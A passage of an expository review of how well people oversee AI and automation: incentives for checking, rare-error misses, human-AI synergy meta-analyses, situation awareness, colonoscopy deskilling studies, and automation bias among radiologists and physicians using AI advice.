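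The best policy was therefore to let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and give the rest to people. A second experiment tested five ways of dividing the work, and its results were within 1.6 points of the predictions from the first. Agarwal and colleagues then used the same method to estimate results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, assuming that people would respond to its probabilities as they had to GPT-4o's.

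| AI | AI alone | People who see the AI's probability | Best division of cases | Share of cases left to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.3% | 74.1% | 75.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 86.4% | 83.0% | 86.7% | 13.9% |

On this evidence, people who see the AI's view and make every decision themselves still get better results with a more accurate AI. But their involvement slightly raises accuracy above what the weaker AI achieves alone, and lowers it below what the better AI achieves alone. Even the best division of cases between people and Sol is only 0.3 points more accurate than Sol alone. The real gain may be smaller, because when Agarwal and colleagues examined 20 of Sol's apparent errors, the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them.

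The task was a mild test of effort. Amateurs fact-checked politically neutral statements for about 45 minutes, with a bonus of 35 cents for each correct answer, and learned the right answer after each one. People who check the same system for years, and seldom hear whether they were right, might let their effort fall much further.

### Paying people to check

If people check less because it isn't worth their while, an employer could pay them more to do it, but the bonus needed rises as the AI becomes more accurate. Suppose a check takes effort that a worker values at ten cents, and always catches the error. If the AI is wrong once in 10 cases, a bonus of $1 for each correct result makes checking worthwhile. If it is wrong once in 1,000 cases, the bonus has to be $100, and the employer must pay it on almost every case, including all those the AI got right anyway.

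Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, the paradox can lead a rational manager to delay adopting a better AI, to use it unsupervised and accept its occasional failures, or to prefer a less reliable one that keeps people engaged. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves more generally that if pay depends only on the accuracy of the final result, the cost of getting people to make any given level of effort grows without limit as the AI approaches perfect accuracy.

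Other ways of paying people may work better. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), people tended to accept an AI's recommendations when their bonus gave them little reason to check. Bonuses that varied with the case improved the joint performance of people and AI. But these bonuses also made the work more demanding, so people completed fewer tasks, and sometimes led people to rely less on the AI even where it was clearly better.

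Bastani and Cachon's work also suggests that predictable weaknesses are easier to supervise than rare, scattered ones. If an AI is reliable on invoices in English but poor on handwritten ones, a checker can focus on the handwritten ones. If it fails on one invoice in a thousand for no visible reason, the checker doesn't know where to look, even if the AI makes fewer errors overall.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

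Paying people can make them try harder, but even people who are trying hard miss things that seldom appear. Psychologists such as Jeremy Wolfe documented this "prevalence effect" in earlier studies of visual search. When targets are rare, people become more willing to answer that nothing is there, so they raise fewer false alarms but miss a larger share of the targets.

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found the same pattern among people who label data, who were more likely to miss targets when targets were rarer. In one of its studies, individuals missed more than half of the targets when 10% of the items were targets. When 90% were targets, the bias reversed, and they wrongly marked more than half of the other items as targets.

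Adding checkers helps little if they all share the bias. Suppose five people vote on each item and their misses are independent. If each has a 30% chance of missing a target, the majority misses 16% of targets. But if each has a 55% chance, the majority misses 59%, which is worse than one person alone. The labelling study observed this reversal when 10% of items were targets.

These labellers were looking for targets, not a machine's mistakes, so applying the result to AI supervision is an inference. It is plausible because an AI's errors can also be rare targets. If an AI is wrong once in a thousand cases, its errors are far rarer than the targets in this study, most of which labellers already missed when 10% of cases contained one. The effort model assumes that a check always works once someone decides to make it. If checks also become less reliable as errors become rarer, the model understates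 how much error-catching declines.

An employer could plant known errors among the real cases and pay people for finding them. Checkers would then see errors more often and have a financial reason to look for them. The method would work best if the planted errors resembled real ones, which is hard to arrange when nobody knows how the system will fail next.

### Whether people and AI do better together

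The results of a single experiment may reflect an unusual task or interface. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' *g*, which is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.23).

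Combinations of people and AI outperformed both when people alone beat the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI when the AI alone beat people (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one study, which used the same interface and equally accurate AIs.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
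| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Their explanation is that people who are good at a task also tend to know when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. If that is right, tasks move one after another from the second row to the first as the AI improves. People then no longer improve on the AI's results, although they still do better with it than without it.

These are mostly older systems. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall gain or loss in its studies from 2022 and 2023, but an update suggests that the penalty is not disappearing. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, and gathered 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35). However,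 only 171 of the effect sizes allow the second comparison, and people audited only small samples of the agents' work.

Much of this research also gave people little chance to learn when the AI was wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found only 10 in which participants were told the right answers as they went along. When people received explanations from the AI but no such feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). With both, the estimate was positive (*g* = 0.3) but too uncertain to rule out zero. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them could explain this result. Still, it gives a reason to expect people to check better where errors come to light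 quickly.

The clearest contrary result comes from *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026), which analysed 667 people who answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then while chatting with an AI. People alone were right 55.5% of the time and GPT-4o alone 71%, but people working with GPT-4o did better than either. People improved even on questions the AI could not solve by itself, and even when they worked with a weak model that scored 39% alone. So people can still contribute when they work with a stronger AI.

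Riedl and Weidmann applied the same method to an older experiment in which people received an AI's advice and explanation but could not reply. People with AI did worse than people alone on every question the AI got wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a milder version of this problem. On cases where the AI had low confidence, its help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points when it was right and made no significant difference when it was wrong. Being able to question the AI may help people notice its mistakes, although the two experiments Riedl and Weidmann compare also differed in their tasks and AIs.

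Dividing the work between people and AI is another way to avoid the penalty. The 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, though this is a correlation. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a study of fact-checking, the AI decided some cases and people decided others, depending on how confident the AI was. Together they reached 90.3%, more than either did alone. Direct help from the AI was useful at first but stopped adding anything once the human raters became more skilled, and showing them the AI's judgements and confidence made them less accurate.

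If people review only the cases where the AI is unsure, they spend their effort where it is most likely to change the answer, but nobody checks the cases where the AI is confident and wrong.

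## Whether people can still take over when the system fails

A person who notices that a system has failed still has to do its work. This takes awareness of the current situation, which can lapse within minutes, and skill at the task, which fades over months or years. Someone may have only one of these. An anaesthetist returning from a break has the skill to manage the patient but may not know what happened in the last ten minutes, while a medical student who watched the monitors throughout knows what happened but lacks the skill to take over.

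### Awareness of the situation

The usual account of situation awareness is Endsley's, which has three levels that slides for a 2021 National Academies event label perception, understanding and prediction. For example, a nurse perceives that a patient's blood pressure has dropped, understands that the patient is probably bleeding, and predicts what will happen without a transfusion. To measure situation awareness in experiments, researchers may ask people what is going on, and may also count mistakes that a well-informed person would not make, such as following a machine's wrong advice.

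Christopher Wickens expected more automation to help while it works and to do more harm when it fails. This is called the "lumberjack effect", after the saying that taller trees fall harder. Linda Onnasch led a 2014 meta-analysis with Wickens and colleagues that tested the effect using 18 experiments. They describe this test in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. In each experiment, people did the same task with at least two degrees of automation, mostly in simulations of process control or aviation.

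The machines differed too much to rank on a common scale, so the researchers ranked only the versions within each experiment, by stage and level, starting with manual work at rank 0. They also ranked the results, counting two versions as tied unless the difference between them was statistically significant.

They then compared the rankings using Kendall's tau. To calculate it, take each pair of versions and see whether the more automated one also gave the better result. If *C* pairs agree in this way and *D* pairs disagree, tau is

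τ = (*C* − *D*) / √(*n*₁ × *n*₂)

where *n*₁ is the number of pairs that differ in automation and *n*₂ is the number that differ in results. Tau is +1 if results always improve with automation, −1 if they always get worse, and 0 if there is no overall trend. Suppose people do best with the most automated of three versions and equally well with the other two. Two pairs agree, none disagree and one ties, so tau is 2 / √(3 × 2), or 0.82.

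| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau | One-sided *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 | 0.0005 |
| Performance after a return to manual work | 9 | −0.34 | 0.03 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.05 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 | 0.06 |

The results fit the pattern Wickens expected, but the evidence for the benefit is much stronger than the evidence for the costs. The tests were one-sided, meaning they could detect an effect only in the predicted direction. Two-sided tests would double the *p*-values, to about 0.06 for the return to manual work and 0.10 for situation awareness. As automation increased, awareness fell in five experiments, showed no trend in four, and rose in two.

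A tau of −0.34 is calculated from ranks, which leave out the size of an effect, so it does not mean that performance fell by 34%. A slightly slower response counts as much as a disaster if both are statistically significant, and a real effect counts as zero if the experiment was too small to detect it. The meta-analysis therefore gives some evidence that more automation makes takeovers harder, but no evidence of how much harder.

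The meta-analysis found no level of automation that gave most of the benefit without the drawbacks, though some researchers had recommended medium levels for that purpose. Each step up in automation seemed to bring some benefit and some drawbacks.

### When the machine chooses the action

The drawbacks seemed to grow most when automation went from only gathering or analysing information to also selecting an action. Six of the experiments compared these two levels of automation. Tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a return to manual work, but only two of the six experiments seem to have measured performance after that return, and both shared authors with the meta-analysis.

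The proposed explanation is the generation effect, a finding from memory research that people remember things better when they produce them themselves. An operator who chooses each action has to keep track of the information the choice depends on. If the machine chooses, the operator can skip that work, and then lacks the information when the machine stops.

This suggests a difference between two kinds of medical software. A program that lists likely diagnoses leaves the doctor to choose the treatment, while one that names a drug and a dose makes that choice too. A doctor who accepts the program's choice may never have worked out why the drug suits this patient or which warning signs to look for. If the program goes down or the patient reacts badly, a doctor who chose the treatment should be better prepared.

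That is an extrapolation, because most of the participants were students working in simulations. The time available to take over probably matters a great deal. A surgeon who loses a navigation system during an operation has to carry on at once, but a doctor in an outpatient clinic can reread the notes before changing a prescription.

Whether people can take over also depends on how the system fails. The figure for returning to manual work comes from complete breakdowns, where everyone can see that the machine has stopped. A program that recommends treatment may fail less visibly, by naming the wrong drug while it appears to work normally, so the doctor has no signal to take over. The meta-analysis counted following wrong advice as a loss of situation awareness, and its evidence on situation awareness was weaker.

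### The nuclear control-room dispute

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubted that these findings applied to experts. In their 2018 paper, *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments had used anyone other than students, and that one of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. Tau was zero wherever these four experiments measured situation awareness or performance after a breakdown. Jamieson and Skraaning accepted the trade-off for simple tasks that students can learn in a few hours, but saw little evidence for it in complex work.

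Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, put licensed operating crews in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. The crews tested the plant's pressure relief system, either by hand or with one of three degrees of help from a computerised procedure system. In each run a valve stuck open. The degree of automation had no detectable effect on how well the crews dealt with the valve or on their workload. Their situation awareness rose with more automation, the opposite of the prediction.

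Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. Their most important objection is that the valve failed but the computerised procedures did not. Software that helps people deal with faults may well help more when it does more, as long as it keeps working. The lumberjack effect concerns cases where the software itself stops or gives wrong instructions.

They also objected to the measure of awareness, which asked operators how important various readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine work and failures. And in their own ratings, operators did report more trouble with being out of the loop at higher degrees of automation, as predicted.

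Only eight crews took part, which Wickens and colleagues thought might be too few. With eight crews, a simple comparison of two conditions has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the average difference is about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the crews' individual differences. That is a very large effect, so failing to find a difference is weak evidence that there was none. The rise in awareness was statistically significant even with so few crews, but that result depends on whether the questions measured awareness at all.

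In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning replied to each criticism and kept their conclusion. Endsley later sided mostly with Wickens, but thought the stuck valve was a fair example of how automation often fails in practice. Endsley added that the crews met a stuck valve in every run, so after the first they probably expected one. They also had no other tasks competing for their attention, which is when people are least likely to lose track of what a machine is doing.

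Endsley also cited a list of 26 aircraft accidents and incidents related to automation, 58% of which involved pilots who were out of the loop. These cases show that experienced professionals can lose awareness, but not how often this happens or whether more automation makes it more common, because the list leaves out flights where pilots took over successfully and flights where automation prevented an accident.

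Both sides accept the laboratory result for people with little experience doing fairly simple tasks. Whether it holds for experts in complex work remains open, as Wickens and colleagues acknowledge. Jamieson and Skraaning's experiment gives some reason to think that automation can help experts deal with a fault outside the automation. This matters in hospitals, where the usual emergency is a problem with the patient, not the software. A program that guides a team through a cardiac arrest might help more as it takes on more of the work, but still leave the team worse off when it skips a step.

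### The Polish colonoscopy study

Evidence about skill comes from colonoscopies on real patients. The doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and removes any they find. AI tools mark suspicious areas on the screen, while the doctor steers the camera and decides what to remove. This automation is modest, and taking over from it just means finding adenomas without the marks. The standard measure of performance is the adenoma detection rate, the percentage of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

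Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. After that, the tool switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. They compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the tool arrived with those from the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the change, when doctors were still getting used to the tool. Nineteen doctors, with an average of 28 years' experience, performed the remaining 1,443 colonoscopies.

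The unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for this change is 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall. Adjusting for patients' age and sex made almost no difference. With the AI switched on, the same doctors had a rate of 25.3%, higher than their unaided rate at the time but no better than their unaided rate before the AI arrived.

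Many trials of AI in colonoscopy compare procedures with and without it after doctors have started using it. If exposure to AI lowers doctors' unaided performance, those trials overstate its benefit. A trial at these centres would have reported a gain of about three points, although detection had fallen by about three points since they introduced AI.

The study had no comparison group of centres without AI, however, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Poland had suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The new patients may have differed in ways the records did not capture, or busier doctors may have hurried. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel.

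The fall was also very uneven. The detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, though the men's change could easily be chance. About two-thirds of the missing detections came from the five women. The centres with the highest rates at the start had the largest falls, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

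It is also unclear what the doctors missed. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, that doctors found per colonoscopy stayed almost the same (0.062 before and 0.063 after), but these are rare enough that the study could have missed a real change.

Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, saw several reasons to be cautious about concluding that AI alone had deskilled the doctors (Science Media Centre Spain, *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, 2025). Sánchez's review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), classes the result as a signal that needs confirmation.

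Even if AI caused the fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. These doctors still did almost half of their colonoscopies without AI, and people with decades of experience seem unlikely to lose an ability in three months while still using it. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the AI become less motivated and less focused without it. That would be more like the drop in effort that makes people check less, and it might go away once a doctor knows that no help is coming.

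### Later studies in Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial of how doctors perform after AI is withdrawn. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, each working first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Before the trial, seven of them had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies, and six had done more. The outcome was the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a measure that does not require a laboratory to confirm that the polyp is an adenoma.

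| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Pedersen and colleagues found that neither group performed significantly better or worse afterwards than before.

The trial could still have missed a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the 95% confidence interval for the odds of finding a polyp after AI, relative to before, runs from 0.76 to 1.12. Starting from a detection rate of 28.3%, this is consistent with a later rate anywhere between about 23% and 31%.

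The result also doesn't directly contradict the Polish one, because Budzyń and colleagues measured unaided work while the doctors were still using AI on other days, and Pedersen and colleagues measured it once the doctors no longer had AI. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that AI might lower unaided performance temporarily, with recovery once doctors stop using it. This would fit a change in attention better than a loss of skill.

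A Japanese study is a closer match to the Polish one, because doctors moved between rooms with and without AI. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, analysed 4,712 colonoscopies at one hospital between 2021 and 2023. Unaided detection did not decline. Doctors who had started with detection rates of at least 25% kept improving at unaided detection, while the others showed no significant change. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) gives the number of doctors as 53, so the result does not depend on only a few people. But doctors normally improve with practice over three years, which could have hidden a loss of skill due to AI.

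The Japanese data may also show a different kind of harm. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter, points out that doctors found larger adenomas and invasive cancers significantly more often without AI than with it, and invasive cancers more than twice as often. The AI may draw doctors' attention to tiny growths and away from dangerous ones. Because the study was not randomised, the patients in the two kinds of room may also have differed in ways the matching missed. If the AI does divert attention from dangerous growths, the detection rate is a poor measure of skill, because a doctor could raise it by finding more harmless growths while missing more cancers.

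AI may make some experienced doctors less thorough when they work without it, but there is no good evidence that using it for a few months or years causes lasting loss of skill. No study here lasted long enough to measure the effects after a decade.

### Skills that trainees never acquire

Most of the people who had to count carbohydrates again after the closed-loop insulin trial recovered that skill, and doctors whose skills have faded can often do the same. But those who have always worked with AI may have no skill to recover. None of the three studies above tested this. All the Polish doctors were veterans, and even the less experienced Norwegians had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial began.

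The Norwegian result for the less experienced group is also hard to interpret. Their final phase came about 17 months after their first, and doctors early in their careers usually improve over that time. If they would have improved without AI, a flat result could mean that AI had slowed their learning. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase, so their individual rates mean very little.

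*Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* (2026) pooled five randomised trials with 3,158 patients. AI increased detection while the endoscopists were using it, but the trials do not show whether doctors who train with AI are competent without it. The meta-analysis identifies this question as the priority for future research.

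*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reported that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better-quality colonoscopies than doctors who had trained conventionally. This is encouraging, since the AI's marks on the screen could teach beginners what to look for. But the study was retrospective and included only six doctors, too few to separate the effect of the training from differences in talent.

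Trainees would probably learn more if the software showed its marks after they had a chance to look, rather than immediately, because they would have to search first. The same software could therefore help or hinder learning, depending on how a hospital uses it.

### Practising without the system

The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) proposes that professionals who work with AI practice without it, as Bainbridge proposed for plant operators. It compares this to the requirement that pilots regularly fly without autopilot.

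The colonoscopy studies give only indirect evidence about this remedy, because neither compared doctors who regularly practised unaided with doctors who always had AI. The Polish doctors already had regular practice without AI, and if AI did cause their detection rate to fall, that practice was not enough to prevent it. The Japanese doctors also worked both with and without AI, and their unaided detection rate did not fall. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor would work with and without AI in a random order. Testing the remedy itself would require assigning some doctors to regular unaided practice and others to none, then switching the AI off for everyone.

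Practice without AI also risks missed polyps if it uses real patients. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in about eight more patients per hundred when they had AI. If that gap reflects real polyps, then in a hundred practice colonoscopies, about eight patients would have a polyp missed that AI might have helped the doctor find. Experienced doctors did not measurably benefit from AI in that trial, so practicing without it would add little risk for their patients. Trainees may therefore put patients at the most risk, although they also have the most to gain from practice. Simulators and recorded colonoscopies avoid this problem, but a recording gives no practice in steering the camera.

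Practice of this kind maintains skill but does little to keep people aware of what the system is doing. A pilot who flew by hand last month may still not know what the autopilot is doing now. Endsley cites several experiments in which displays that showed more of the automation's activity reduced or removed the usual loss of performance. Another option is to train people with automation that sometimes fails. Earlier research had found that such training affects how people work with a machine, but none of the 18 experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis used it, so their participants may have been less prepared than well-trained professionals would be.

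Sánchez proposes auditing how well clinicians perform without AI, which would at least show whether a hospital has a problem. Routine records are a poor way to do this for individual doctors. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in one doctor's detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%, a hospital would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies from before the fall and 820 from after it. The Polish doctors averaged 42 each in the three months before AI was introduced. A hospital could pool its doctors' results, but that would hide an individual whose performance had dropped sharply. Giving every doctor the same set of recorded colonoscopies, with known adenomas, would need far fewer cases because differences between patients would no longer matter. Doctors would still know they were being tested, so the test could detect lost skill but might miss the lapse in attention that Budzyń and colleagues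 suspect.

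## How clinicians respond to decision support

A doctor who uses clinical decision support still makes the final decision, but can catch the system's errors only by telling good advice from bad. Doctors can fail by following wrong advice or by ignoring right advice. Researchers call the tendency to follow wrong advice automation bias. The term also covers missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a radiologist overlooks a tumour that the software did not mark.

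The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence of automation bias in medical diagnosis, but adds that its size and persistence seem to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. It describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with help from AI suggestions. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, or when they already thought well of AI. Dell'Acqua's model predicts the effect of effort, but does not include people's attitudes to AI.

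### Wrong advice on scans

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known medical experiment. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps determine the next step in a patient's care. The radiologists thought a new AI system was suggesting the categories, but the experimenters had made up the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

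| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years in the job, resisted wrong AI suggestions much better than less experienced radiologists, but did hardly any better when the suggestions were right. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow suggestions that made a mammogram look more suspicious than it was.

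These figures do not show how much harm the wrong advice did, because the radiologists never read mammograms without the system, as the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging notes. The gap between the two columns combines the help from right advice with the harm from wrong advice. Suppose inexperienced radiologists would have rated 60% of these mammograms correctly without the system. Right advice would then have raised their accuracy by 20 percentage points, and wrong advice would have lowered it by 40.

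Sánchez adds that the readings had no consequences, and that the system was wrong far more often than those in clinical use. It isn't clear whether the high error rate made the radiologists more or less likely to follow the system's errors. They saw an error in nearly every third case, which gave them many chances to become suspicious, so they might follow a rare error from a good system even more readily.

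A pilot study, *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, found a similar gap in mammography. Radiologists were right 78% of the time when the AI was right and 28% when it was wrong. But they were right in 65% of decisions when they consulted the AI and 61% when they did not. The two sets of cases may have differed, but this suggests that a large gap can occur alongside a small overall benefit.

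Studies in which the same people also work unaided give a clearer estimate of the harm. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, weak bulges in an artery, on 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans the AI had marked a harmless structure as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI but only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. Each group was small, but extensive experience seems to have protected readers completely here, which it did not do in the mammography experiment.

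The effects were smaller among the dermatologists in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, who classified 24 cases alone and then with AI support. Right advice raised their accuracy by 3 points and wrong advice lowered it by 7. If these effects stayed constant, the AI would have to be right in more than 70% of cases for the gains to outweigh the losses, so it could regularly mislead doctors and still improve their accuracy overall.

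Clinicians can also be misled when an AI fails to flag something. Sánchez describes a study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 mammograms with and without AI. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye-tracking showed that they looked at those cancers less often and for less time when using AI, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. In many cases they had barely looked, so they had little opinion of their own to weigh against the AI's. The study had only ten readers, and its test set contained far more AI errors than a normal screening day would, but the comparison with unaided reading makes it stronger evidence of harm than the better-known experiment.

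Automation may not be the main reason physicians follow wrong advice. *Investigating physician trust in AI systems* describes an experiment in which physicians received advice on chest X-rays, labelled as coming from either an AI or a fellow radiologist. According to Sánchez, wrong advice misled them to a similar extent under both labels. Part of what people call automation bias may be how doctors ordinarily take advice when they are unsure.

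### Wrong advice from language models

A language model's fluent prose may make a wrong diagnosis sound well founded. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested whether doctors trained in AI could resist this effect. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group received unaltered recommendations, while the other group's contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

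Physicians given flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others. The adjusted difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Only half of the cases contained errors, so if there was no loss on the rest, the loss would average about 28 points per flawed case. Participants could choose whether to use the model, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

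The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped, but not enough. It also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether physicians with flawed advice did worse than physicians with no advice. On the three cases with good advice, they may well have done better than they would have without it.

Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, compared doctors' diagnoses with and without an AI assistant. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 live spoken consultations with patients played by a language model. In randomly chosen consultations, the assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask. Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and the right one was among them in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it.

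The assistant also ran during the unaided consultations, hidden from the doctors, which let Cusacovich and colleagues count how often doctors made the same mistake as the AI without seeing its suggestions. When the AI's leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of the assisted consultations and 38.8% of the unaided ones, so the first figure alone would overstate automation bias. The 17-point difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09), though the study was small enough to miss a serious effect.

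Real AI errors probably coincide with doctors' own errors more often than errors invented for an experiment do, because an unusual set of symptoms can mislead both. An experiment that plants errors is therefore likely to show the AI leading doctors away from a right answer. In practice, the AI may often confirm a mistake they were already making, which removing the AI would not prevent.

Cusacovich and colleagues chose difficult cases, and the doctors could not consult any other reference in either condition, so the benefit may be smaller in an ordinary clinic. Medsys AI, which makes the assistant, employs at least one of the authors.

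### Whether explanations help doctors reject errors

If a system's output includes reasons, a doctor might be able to spot a bad one. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this with 101 American radiologists in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and at least one scan, either without AI or with GPT-4's output in one of three formats.

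| What the radiologists saw | GPT-4 was right | Radiologists' gain over no AI | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (could be chance) | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points (could be chance) | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

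Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning got the best results. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that such reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors, but these radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw almost no explanation (last column). The reasoning more likely improved results by making radiologists more willing to accept correct diagnoses.

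GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it wrote out its reasoning. Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this advantage in two ways. Step-by-step reasoning still did better when they adjusted statistically for whether the model was right. It had no significant effect when they used only cases where the model was equally right or wrong in every format, but this excluded many cases where AI support could have made a difference.

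The figures for wrong diagnoses are also uncertain, because an 80% accurate model makes only four errors on 20 cases, and those errors fell on different cases in different formats. Still, the ranked list did very badly. Doctors use such lists to keep alternatives in mind, but radiologists who saw one usually settled on its first entry even when it was wrong.

Explanations that point to a place on the image have helped radiologists more. A saliency map colours the parts of an image that most influenced the AI's output. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* describes a study by Julian Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists who saw these maps were 4.7 points more accurate at identifying lung lesions than those who saw only the AI's output, and were better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*,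 a pilot study of chest X-rays, a box around the suspicious region improved radiologists' performance whether the AI was right or wrong. Wrong results also misled them less when they believed the hospital would delete the AI's result instead of keeping it in the patient's file.

Sánchez suggests why the type of explanation might matter. A doctor can easily check a marked spot by looking at it, whereas checking a diagnosis argued in fluent prose takes much the same reasoning as making one. Nobody has tested this directly, but it fits the results above. It would also mean that explanations are least useful for rejecting errors when the doctor most needs help with the reasoning.

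Warning clinicians that a recommendation may be wrong can help even when giving reasons for it does not. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians were also shown ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark. For each recommendation, they saw a numerical rating and a traffic light, based on the combined judgements of three models from different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

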